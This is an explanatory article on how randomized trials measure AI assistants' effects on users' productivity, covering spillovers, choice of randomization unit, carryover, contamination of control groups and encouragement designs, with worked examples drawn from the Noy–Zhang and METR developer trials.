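# Why testing AI assistants on single tasks can miss their net effect on users

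## What a single-task trial measures and what it leaves out

AI assistants are programs, most now built on large language models, that draft text, write code, answer questions or carry out chores for people. Employers, schools and governments want to know whether people end up better off for having one. Researchers usually test this with a randomized trial. They give the assistant to a randomly chosen group, assign everyone the same task, and compare how fast or how well people do it with and without the assistant. A single-task trial is an experiment that makes this comparison on one assigned task and measures only that task.

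Anyone deciding whether to adopt an assistant usually needs to know its net effect, which is the change that having the assistant causes, over a stated period, in everything a person values or produces. This can differ from the effect measured in a single-task trial because of spillovers, which are effects on a task, time or person other than the intended one. For example, an assistant might help someone finish a report faster but slow their work that afternoon or irritate a colleague. It might also free the afternoon for better things, in which case the trial underestimates the assistant's benefit.

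*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on generative AI and work and found that over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. It judged simplicity by how much knowledge a task needs, how clear its goal is, how closely it is connected to other tasks and how much context it requires.

### Two trials, almost three years apart

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports what is probably still the best-known trial of this kind. Noy and Zhang, two MIT economists, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through an online panel, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each participant did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. The tasks were designed to take 20 to 30 minutes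 each, and participants could earn bonuses for quality. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used which tool.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the treated group took 11 minutes less. Grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations, which would move a text from the middle of the ranking of unassisted texts to about two-thirds of the way up. The trial ran in January and February 2023 on GPT-3.5, so the 11-minute saving isn't a reliable estimate for current models. Researchers still use the trial's design.

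Noy and Zhang did look a little beyond the task. The treated group reported enjoying the work more, by about half a standard deviation, and participants were surveyed again two weeks and two months later. At two months, 42% of the treated group reported using ChatGPT in their job in the past week, compared with 27% of controls. So the experiment changed how some people worked for weeks afterwards, but usage data can't show whether their work improved.

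Noy and Zhang acknowledged that their experiment "captured only direct, immediate effects" on productivity. It did not record what participants did with the 11 minutes they saved. It included no later task without ChatGPT, so it could not have detected a gain or loss in people's own writing. The graders' reading time was not an outcome, and no real customer or donor received any of the texts. The most serious gap may be the work of checking. The tasks did not demand precise factual accuracy, and a third of the treated group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited. Those who did edit were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting the text in. In an office, somebody would have had to check those texts, quite possibly somebody other than the writer.

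Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran a similar, more recent trial, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss asking them to diagnose a business problem from a short report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-4.1 in a chat window. Access raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among people who had completed less than half of a postsecondary degree and by 0.834 among the rest. It cut the time taken by about 1 minute for the less educated group and 1.5 minutes for the more educated group, from roughly 10.5 minutes.

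In the 2023 trial, time fell by about 40% and quality rose moderately, while in the Argentine trial, which ran in late 2025, time fell by 9 to 15% and quality rose sharply. The quality gains are in standard deviations that aren't directly comparable between the trials, and in Argentina a language model graded the answers, with human graders checking a tenth of them. The difference in results affects what a trial designer should worry about missing. When an assistant saves 11 minutes, the main unknown is how people use that time. When it saves one, there is little time to redirect, and the open questions are how the email affects its recipient and what the writer learned from the task.

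Company trials follow the pattern too. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the design-software firm Figma, reports a trial of Figma's own AI tool with 50 designers and 50 product managers. Across three set edits, participants with the tool took about 20% less time, although designers analyzed separately showed no statistically significant saving. The 20% covers only people who finished the tasks, which weakens the comparison because the tool may affect who finishes. A moderator stopped the clock once a design matched a reference picture. Real projects have no such picture, and the trial did not time the rounds of review that they go through afterward.

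### What random assignment buys

Some notation helps show exactly what these numbers estimate. For one person, Y(1) is the number of minutes the task would take her if researchers offered her the assistant, and Y(0) is the number it would take if they didn't. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can compute this difference, because she does the task under only one of these conditions.

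Observing the same person twice, first without the treatment and then with it, doesn't quite reveal the treatment's effect. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a headache that persists without treatment and later goes away after an aspirin, though it might have gone away by then anyway. The same person at two different times counts as two units, and each is still missing one potential outcome.

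Random assignment gets around this problem, but only for averages. If a coin toss decides who gets the offer, the two groups differ only by chance. The treated group's average outcome minus the control group's is then an unbiased estimate of the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the trial. "Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average across all possible results of the coin tosses.

The 1 and the 0 mark whether a person was offered the assistant. Neither Noy and Zhang nor Cruces and colleagues forced anyone to use it, so both report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the assistant, whether or not the person uses it. In the 2023 trial, 80% of the treated group took up the offer, while 10 to 20% of the control group seem to have used ChatGPT on their own. Use therefore differed between the groups by about 60 to 70 percentage points. If the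 offer changed people's times only by changing whether they used ChatGPT, then the people whose use depended on the offer saved roughly 16 to 18 minutes (11 minutes divided by 0.7 or 0.6), which is called the complier effect. In the Argentine trial, 84% of the treated group used the assistant, and Cruces and colleagues suspected 13% of the controls of using AI. For an employer deciding how much to pay for licences, the intention-to-treat effect is usually the better guide, because some of the staff will ignore the software too.

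There is an assumption hiding in the brackets. Writing Y(1) implies that a person's result depends on her own offer and on nobody else's. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, spell out how much this rules out. With N people and two conditions there are 2^N possible patterns of assignment, and in principle each person could have a different outcome under every one of them. For a trial with ten participants that makes 1,024 potential outcomes each. The no-interference assumption cuts them to two. It forms one half of what the statistician Donald Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. (The other half is that the treatment comes in only one version.)

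Athey and Imbens think the assumption is reasonable in many cases and unrealistic in many others. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) calls it "in many cases implausible". Vaccination is the classic case where it fails, since one person's shot also protects the neighbours. Teaching some pupils may affect their classmates, and training some job seekers may affect the prospects of others. The assumption looks fine for Noy and Zhang's participants, who were strangers to one another, recruited online for short individual jobs.

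### The net effect as a sum

Suppose, then, that the assumption holds and the estimate is as good as it looks. It still covers only the first term of a longer sum:

net effect = a·ΔM + Σ b·ΔO + c·ΔL + Σ d·ΔP

Each Δ is a change that the assistant causes over the chosen period, and Σ means "add these up". The weights a to d convert minutes, grades and skill into a common unit, and choosing them is a separate problem. To illustrate the terms, suppose a woman runs the office of a small charity and writes a weekly report for its trustees.

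- **ΔM, the measured task.** Her report takes 17 minutes instead of 27 and reads slightly better. A single-task trial estimates this term.
- **ΔO, her other activities.** She spends the ten minutes ringing a donor whom she would otherwise have put off until next week.
- **ΔL, her later ability.** A year on, the trustees ask her to draft a statement during a meeting, with no assistant at hand. A year of assisted reports may have left her slower at this, or may have taught her a better way to lay out an argument.
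- **ΔP, other people.** The treasurer has to read the report, which now runs to four pages instead of two.

The weights must be set so that no minute is counted twice. If the first term already includes the full value of her ten minutes, the second should include only how much more or less the phone call was worth.

In this invented example, where every minute counts equally, small changes in the other terms alter the net effect. She saves 10 minutes a week. If three trustees each need 4 extra minutes to read a longer report, the charity loses 2 minutes overall that week. If the report is clearer and saves each trustee 2 minutes, the charity gains 16. A single-task trial would correctly measure her saving as 10 minutes in both cases.

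Whether ΔL can be left out also depends on the length of the period. It is close to zero over one afternoon, so omitting it does no harm, but over five years it could outweigh all the other terms in the sum.

### Incomplete estimates and biased ones

The estimate in the trustees' case is correct but incomplete, and completing it requires measuring more outcomes. Recruiting more participants would make the figure of 10 more precise but would provide no information about the readers.

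A different failure occurs when the assistant also affects the people or tasks used for comparison, which biases the estimate itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 rules for trials of AI's effects on people, gives an office example in which an employee with the assistant passes AI-written templates to teammates in the control group. Suppose the job takes 30 minutes if nobody in the office has an assistant, 20 minutes with one, and 26 minutes for a teammate with borrowed templates. The trial will show a saving of 6 minutes, but the saving compared with an office that has no assistant is 10. Measuring more outcomes or sampling more people from the same teams would not fix this. Researchers have to randomize differently, for instance by assigning whole teams rather than individuals.

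A trial can also overestimate a benefit. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) imagines an experiment that gives better nets to a random sample of fishermen. Suppose the fishermen all share one lake and used to catch 100 fish each. After half of them get new nets, those with new nets catch 120 each and the others catch 80. Comparing the two groups suggests a gain of 40 fish per new net, but the total catch has not changed, and giving everyone new nets might add nothing.

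The same event can cause either failure, which is probably why people confuse them. If the teammate with the borrowed templates is outside the trial, the total leaves out his saving, but if he is in the control group, his saving biases the estimate. Something similar can happen when one person does some tasks with help and others without. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who sees an algorithm's advice on only some cases, and proves that the judge's shifting responsiveness to the advice makes the cases interfere with one another.

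Control participants sometimes quietly use an assistant of their own, a separate problem that the 2026 guidelines classify as contamination. This narrows the difference in assistant use between the groups, as it did in both trials above, and so makes the assistant look less useful than it is.

The main problem with Noy and Zhang's estimate is that it is incomplete. The participants were strangers doing short, self-contained jobs, which protects the estimate from interference but also hides the other effects that make up the net effect. Those effects do arise in trials inside real firms, but so does interference. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put typical productivity gains at 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. Some of that gap may reflect losses that controlled trials miss, but field studies also differ in their tasks, tools and take-up, so the gap does not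 measure the missing effects.

### Missing gains

A single-task trial can leave out benefits as well as the losses its critics often assume. After the email task, Cruces and colleagues removed the assistant and asked everyone follow-up questions about the same business problem. Less educated participants who had worked with the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than their controls. For the more educated, the difference was 0.071, too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is modest because the questions came straight after the task and covered the same material. Still, ΔL was positive for the less educated group, and a trial that stopped at the email would have understated their benefit.

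Because of the borrowed templates, the trial understates the time saved in two ways. The templates lower the estimated saving from 10 minutes to 6, and the result leaves out the 4 minutes that each teammate saves.

Researchers have been slow to plan for these effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists spillover and interference among the threats that earlier standards for AI studies neglect. It recommends randomizing at the level where the interference happens. This seems to be rare in programming research. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 17 randomized studies, only one of which assigned groups rather than individuals. It also reports that studies commonly neglect carryover, meaning effects of an earlier assisted task that last into a later unassisted one.

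The guidelines also recommend that researchers decide in advance which harms to look for, such as skill atrophy, over-reliance and disrupted workflows. This is sound advice, but almost every category on the list is a loss. Researchers who want to measure the net effect should also decide in advance which unintended gains to look for. The guidelines come from a workshop paper, which acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

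A template for stating results may help readers by making the author name the population, the task, the comparison and the period. Stated this way, Noy and Zhang's finding on speed is that offering ChatGPT to college-educated professionals doing short writing jobs online cut the time for one job by about 11 minutes (roughly 8 to 14, based on the published confidence interval), compared with no offer, within a single session in early 2023.

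## Choosing whether to randomize tasks, people or periods

Each participant in Noy and Zhang's trial did only one task after the researchers assigned ChatGPT, so randomizing by person was the same as randomizing by task. Most jobs involve many tasks a week, so researchers can randomly assign an AI assistant for each task, for each week or once for each person. Statisticians call the task, week or person being randomized the unit of randomization.

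Randomizing small units, such as tasks, gives a precise answer from few people, because someone who does twenty tasks supplies twenty random assignments. But she does her assisted and unassisted tasks in the same working week and remembers earlier tasks as she does later ones, so the assistant can change how long both kinds take. This biases the comparison as the borrowed templates did, but within one person.

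### A coin toss for each task

Suppose a woman's ten weekly tasks take 60 minutes each without AI, or 600 minutes in all. In a trial she gets AI for five of them, chosen at random, and those five take 50 minutes each. But supervising the AI interrupts her other work, so the other five tasks take 66 minutes each. Comparing 50 with 66 gives a saving of 24%, but her ten tasks take 580 minutes in all, only 3% less than without AI.

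The spillover could also have the opposite sign. Perhaps she learns something reusable from the AI's work, so the other five tasks fall to 55 minutes each. Comparing 50 minutes with 55 gives a saving of 9%, but her week is 12.5% shorter, at 525 minutes.

The task comparison is biased because it uses the unassisted tasks as its baseline, and AI can affect those too. If AI saves *a* minutes on each assisted task and adds *s* minutes to each unassisted one, the comparison shows a saving of *a* + *s* minutes per task. But the half-AI week, with five tasks of each kind, saves only 5(*a* − *s*) minutes in total. The assistant therefore looks better if it slows down the unassisted tasks and worse if it speeds them up. In the first week, *a* is 10 and *s* is 6, so the comparison shows a saving of 16 minutes per task, while the whole week is only 20 minutes shorter.

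The researchers could not work out the 3% from their own data. Every participant has AI for about half of her tasks, so nobody works a week without it, and the data never include the 60-minute figure.

Neither trial shows how long a week's work would take with AI on all ten tasks, either. If supervising the AI disturbs only unassisted work, ten tasks would take 50 minutes each, or 500 in total, a saving of 17%. But each AI task might instead add 1.2 minutes to every other task that week, assisted or not. Five AI tasks would then add 6 minutes to each unassisted task, which would also explain the 66 minutes. Each assisted task's 50 minutes would already include 4.8 minutes of disturbance from the other four. With nine others, the disturbance would be 10.8 minutes, so each task would take 56 minutes and the saving would be 7%. The same calculation for the helpful spillover gives 45 minutes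 per task.

| Saving | AI slows the other tasks | AI speeds up the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tasks within the half-AI week | 24% | 9% |
| Half-AI week against no-AI week | 3% | 12.5% |
| All-AI week, if spillover reaches only unassisted tasks | 17% | 17% |
| All-AI week, if spillover reaches every task equally | 7% | 25% |

Randomizing tasks is safest when they are short and unrelated and people finish one before starting the next.

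### What larger units cost

Randomizing tasks is attractive mainly because it needs far fewer people. Imagine a trial in which 16 people each do ten tasks a week for two weeks, for 320 tasks in total. The average task takes 60 minutes. Task times vary around a person's average with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, each person's weekly averages vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and average times vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 minutes.

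If half of the *n* units get the assistant, the standard error of the estimated effect is √(4*V*/*n*), where *V* is the variance of a unit's average time. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate will differ from the true effect by chance. For single tasks, *V* is 30², or 900, as long as the researchers assign the assistant to half of each person's tasks each week, so that differences between people and weeks cancel out. For one person's week, *V* is 10² + 30²/10, or 190. For a whole person, it is 15² + 10²/2 + 30²/20, or 320.

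Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. The table shows the smallest saving each version of this trial would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the assistant helps everyone about equally.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard error | Smallest saving likely to be detected | People needed to match the task design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 320 | 3.4 minutes | 9 minutes | 16 |
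| One person's week | 32 | 4.9 minutes | 14 minutes | 34 |
| Person | 16 | 8.9 minutes | 25 minutes | 114 |

Collecting more tasks from the same 16 people adds little precision to the person-level trial. Even years of records would not bring its standard error below 7.5 minutes, because a few unusually fast people may land in one group by chance. Recording everyone's speed before the trial and adjusting for it improves precision somewhat.

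Randomizing people takes more participants than randomizing tasks, but it lets researchers answer a more useful question. When one group has AI for everything and the other has it for nothing, the trial compares an all-AI week with a no-AI week, so the total effect includes all the spillovers among a person's own tasks. Researchers still have to measure that total. If they randomize people and then time only one chosen task, they remove the bias, but their estimate is incomplete.

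Even when a trial randomizes people, one person's use of AI can affect others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but with AI agents, which carry out longer jobs on their own, part of the gain did not reach the firms' output. Colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments on it and sent more of it back. A trial that randomized individual programmers could miss this extra review work, or could spread it across the treatment and control groups if they shared reviewers. Such spillovers are the usual reason for randomizing groups of people instead of individuals.

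### Alternating periods

In a crossover trial, each person works for one period with the assistant and one without, in random order. Half the people might have it in week 1 and the rest in week 2. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in speed between them, and an unusually busy week cancels out because it affects both groups. A switchback trial randomly decides whether the assistant is available in each of many periods, often for a whole office or system at once. Ride-hailing companies test prices this way because drivers in the same city compete for the same passengers.

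Spillovers within a week now correctly count towards that week's total, but effects can still carry over from a week with the assistant into a week without it. Suppose the assistant cuts the time per task from 60 minutes to 50, but people need 64 minutes the following week because they are fixing work the AI left behind. Those who had the AI first show a saving of 14 minutes, and those who had it second show 10. The crossover estimate is the average, 12 minutes, which is too high by 2 minutes, half of the carryover. If the assistant instead left people with useful notes that cut the next week's tasks to 56 minutes, the estimate would be 8 minutes, which is too low.

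The standard remedy is a washout, a gap between periods long enough for the earlier effect to fade. Researchers either pause the trial or discard the first data after each switch. In the 16-person example, dropping the first of five days from each week would raise the standard error only from 4.9 to 5.2 minutes. That small loss of precision is worthwhile if one day is enough. Often nobody knows how long the gap must be, and some carryover never washes out because people can't unlearn a lesson. A skill that has faded may also take months to return.

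Discarding days can also hide part of the assistant's net effect, which includes the time people spend untangling its work. If all of that time falls on the Monday after a week with the AI and the researchers discard Mondays, the comparison between weeks is cleaner but leaves that time out. It would be better to report the discarded days separately.

Carryover is hard to detect. Researchers can check whether people who had AI first took longer over the two weeks combined than people who had it second, but this compares different people, so differences in personal speed add noise again. In the example, each person's two weekly averages add up to roughly 110 to 120 minutes, and the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 18 minutes, which is too large to detect a carryover of 4 minutes. Researchers who suspect carryover can use the first week alone, which no earlier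 period could have affected, but that leaves them with a short person-level trial and its lower power.

Longer periods dilute carryover. An after-effect that lasts one day distorts half of a two-day period and a tenth of a ten-day one. But longer periods also mean fewer random assignments and give people more opportunity to plan around the schedule. Someone who knows she will have AI next week may save her dullest jobs for it, so neither week reflects her normal work.

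### METR's trial in early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran what is probably the best-known trial that randomized tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help improve, and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their project for five years on average.

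Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

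Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

Listing the tasks before randomizing them avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can increase both without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this produced the 19% estimate.

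The list of tasks was fixed, but their size could still vary somewhat. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they had AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at the ten developers with both kinds of task and estimated the ratio of lines added at between 1.22 and 2.57. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into doing more. Becker and colleagues found that developers who noticed their AI tasks growing were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation, although the finding relies on the developers' own impressions.

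Screen recordings suggest that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The 19% slowdown comes from comparing tasks done by the same people over the same weeks, so either spillover from the ten-task example could have affected it. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and sometimes worked on several at once. If AI work left them more tired or distracted, their unassisted tasks also took longer than usual, and the true slowdown on AI tasks was larger than 19%. If AI work taught them things that sped up their unassisted tasks, the true slowdown was smaller. Becker and colleagues list the order of completion among ten factors whose influence on the result is unclear.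 I would not expect a large bias with tools that needed so much attention, but the trial's results can't rule one out.

### The study that began in August 2025

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, again randomizing by task, and reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

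Allowing AI changed completion time by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping, mainly because of which developers and tasks had dropped out.

An increasing share of developers refused to join or stay, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial can't measure a saving on a task that nobody submits. Suppose AI saves 5% on six of someone's ten one-hour tasks and 60% on the other four. If she withholds those four, the trial will measure a 5% saving, although AI would save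 27% across all ten.

Some developers submitted tasks and then left them unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One completed no unassisted tasks. If people mostly abandon the slow, tedious tasks, the average time for the remaining unassisted tasks will be too low, making AI look less useful than it is.

Some developers had also begun choosing tasks that suited AI agents. Saving time on those tasks isn't the same as doing more valuable work. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the speedup on the tasks people would have done without AI and the speedup on the tasks they choose with it. The tasks in both METR trials probably fall between those two sets.

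Developers also often did unrelated work while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. For example, a task that takes an hour by hand might need 10 minutes of instructions, 40 minutes of the agent working alone and 10 minutes of checking. A developer who records all 60 minutes shows no saving, although she had 40 minutes for something else. If she records only her own 20 minutes, she shows a saving of 67%, even if switching back and forth slowed down her other job. If that other job is also in the trial, it may be one of the unassisted tasks, in which case the ten-task problem applies in full.

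METR (2026) concludes that assigning tasks one at a time may understate what AI can do for people who run agents in parallel. The evidence is tentative and comes from 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each job would have taken without AI, and the resulting time savings on assisted work ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise skip.

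METR thinks the true speedup is larger than its estimates because the missing developers and tasks are those with the highest expected gains. Interviews with participants supported this view. But this reasoning assumes that expectations are roughly right, and in the first trial developers expected a large speedup and were slowed down. So a refusal to work without AI shows that someone likes using it or believes it helps, but is weaker evidence that it saves time.

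The later data modestly support METR's view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD calculated that the overall speedup would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the biggest gainers. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speedups, including the one-hour cutoff, and gave no confidence intervals, so the 20% is an illustration of how much selection might matter. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

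Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from withholding individual tasks. METR considered this design but noted that more people would probably refuse to take part and that the trial would have less statistical power. It is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which are one of several possible ways to reduce refusals.

### METR's work since February 2026

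METR does not appear to have published another trial comparing AI with no AI by early December 2026. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. These are respondents' own estimates, and METR warned that participants in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

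METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined evidence from inside the company, but it was not a randomized trial. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The newest experiment, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), returns to a single task. It randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the researchers set the task, participants can't withhold it, and they may object less to an older model than to none. But the pilot doesn't estimate the benefit of AI over no AI, and it leaves out the rest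 of a participant's work.

### Signs that the unit was too small

A paper's methods section should state what the researchers assigned at random, so that readers can consider what the assisted and unassisted units had in common. One person's tasks all draw on her attention, and unfinished work in a project can carry over from one week to another. The sample size can mislead, because a study of 800 tasks may sound large even if it covers the work of only 57 people.

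Spillover is more likely if participants could work on AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks in the same hour, choose the order after random assignment, or leave an agent running in the background. Becker and colleagues report that developers did the first two. If participants used long-running agents and the paper doesn't mention overlap between tasks, its task times are hard to interpret.

The unassisted tasks can reveal the problem. In the ten-task example, they took 66 minutes, but the same woman used to need 60. A paper that reports how long similar work took before the trial lets readers make this comparison, although other things may have changed since. Total hours and total output per person also help. If tasks with AI were 24% shorter but everyone still finished at the usual time with the usual amount done, something else must have offset the time saved.

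Randomizing tasks also lets researchers test for spillover without collecting extra data. By chance, some weeks will have three AI tasks out of ten and others seven. If unassisted tasks take longer in the weeks with more AI tasks, the assistant is probably affecting them. The test works only if people did not choose which tasks to do in which week, and it needs a large sample. In the example, each additional AI task in a week adds 1.2 minutes to each unassisted one. With 160 unassisted tasks and a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the standard error on that estimate would be about 1.6 minutes, so a trial of that size could easily miss a real spillover.

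## Finding a comparison group when most people already use AI

Whether researchers randomize people, weeks or tasks, they need some without AI to compare with the rest. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang could largely get this comparison by offering ChatGPT to only half of their participants. In the Argentine email trial in late 2025, Cruces and colleagues found that 68% of the less educated participants and 77% of the more educated ones had used AI before. Researchers now mostly have to take AI away from people who are used to it. Some refuse, and others agree but use it anyway.

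### Which way the result is wrong

Prior use affects how well someone works without AI. Suppose a weekly task took a woman 50 minutes before she had an assistant and takes her 40 minutes with it, a saving of 10 minutes. Researchers then take the assistant away for a month. If she is out of practice and needs 55 minutes, the trial will show a saving of 15 minutes. If she has learned better methods from the assistant and needs only 46, the trial will show a saving of 6. An employer deciding whether to cancel its licences needs the trial's figure, whether that is 15 or 6, but an employer deciding whether to buy them needs the original 10. Recruiting people who have never used AI avoids this problem, but they have had no practice with it and may have avoided it because they had little to gain, so their results probably understate what typical users gain.

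Secret AI use by the control group shrinks the measured benefit, as in the two writing trials. If AI saves every user 10 minutes, and 90% of the treated group and 30% of the controls use it, the groups will differ by only 6 minutes on average. Secret use also shrinks measured harms, so a trial with many secret users could miss a real loss of skill. The measured benefit shrinks further if the controls who break the rules are those who gain most from AI.

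Control participants who use AI are hard to catch. Cruces and colleagues told participants to stay on the experiment's page and recorded who left it. During the task, 31% of controls left, compared with 19% of the treated group. The platform also saved a copy of each answer every minute. Among the controls who had left the page, stray emojis, bullet points and fragments of chatbot conversation revealed AI use by 6% of the whole control group, and sudden jumps in word count suggested it for another 7%. These checks would have missed someone who read an AI's answer on a phone and retyped it slowly, and the word-count check might have wrongly flagged someone who drafted a reply in another program and pasted it in.

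Researchers can also block AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the control group could search with Google, but the researchers switched off its AI features and blocked the major AI sites. They accepted that students don't normally search this way. Blocking measures the effect of AI compared with no AI, but an employer may want to know what a new assistant adds to the AI its staff already have. Blocking also works best in a single supervised session. In longer studies, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, people in the control group can use AI after hours.

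Refusal usually makes AI look less useful, as it probably did in METR's second trial. Dropout after random assignment can bias the result in either direction. The assistant will seem less helpful if the controls who struggle most without AI give up, because the remaining controls will look unusually capable, and more helpful if people who find it useless leave the treated group. Those who stay may also react to their assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that some controls may lose heart because they missed out, which makes the assistant look better, while others may try harder to compensate, which makes it look worse.

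### Randomly encouraging people to use AI

Researchers can randomly offer some people something that makes them more likely to use AI, instead of forbidding others to use it. The offer might be a training session or a paid licence, like the ones randomly chosen staff received in the Microsoft Copilot trial. Economists call this an encouragement design. Nobody has to give up AI, so fewer people refuse to take part, and people in the control group can use it without breaking the study's rules.

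Suppose 60% of a company's staff already use AI for a certain weekly task. Among staff who get the offer, use rises to 80%, and the average time spent on the task is 0.5 hours a week lower than among those who don't get it. Of every 100 people with the offer, 60 would have used AI anyway and 20 still don't use it. If the offer makes no difference to those 80, the remaining 20 account for the whole saving of 50 hours. They save 2.5 hours each, which is the complier effect:

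0.5 ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 2.5 hours

This also assumes that the offer did not put anyone off using AI.

The drawback is that the trial needs far more people. Dividing by 0.2 makes the standard error five times as large, and a standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so matching the precision of a trial with full compliance takes 25 times as many participants. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of 5 across people, a trial in which everyone did as assigned would need about 126 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-hour saving. The encouragement design would need about 3,140, or about 5,300 with the stricter significance threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI (0.005 instead of 0.05).

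A stronger offer greatly reduces the number of people the trial needs. If it raised use from 60% to 100%, the trial would need only 6.25 times as many people as one with full compliance.

The 2.5 hours applies only to the 20 people whose use changed. The 60 who took up AI without encouragement may well gain more from it, and the trial can't measure what they would lose without it. So the result can help an employer decide whether to promote AI to the rest of its staff, but it is much less useful for working out what AI has already done for the company.

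The method fails if the offer affects people in any way other than through their own use of AI. Suppose the company makes the offer to whole offices, chosen at random. All four situations in this table produce the same average saving of 0.5 hours, so the calculated complier effect is 2.5 hours in each.

| What happens in an office of 100 | True saving for each of the 20 new users | Effect on the others |
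|---|---|---|
| Only new users are affected | 2.5 hours | None |
| New users write clearer documents, which helps colleagues | 1.5 hours | All 80 save 0.25 hours |
| Colleagues have to check new users' work | 3.5 hours | All 80 lose 0.25 hours |
| The training also helps existing users | 1.75 hours | The 60 existing users save 0.25 hours |

The 0.5 hours is correct in every row because it is the average effect of making the offer to a whole office. The error comes from dividing by 0.2, which counts any effects on the other 80 people as effects on the 20 new users. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *Principles and Guidelines* to make the intention-to-treat effect the main result and use the complier effect as a check.

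If the company instead chooses individuals within each office, spillovers from colleagues who use AI reach the controls, and the 0.5-hour difference is wrong too. Suppose these spillovers save each control 0.1 hours. The difference between the groups falls to 0.4 hours and the calculated complier effect falls to 2 hours, so the division makes the error five times as large.

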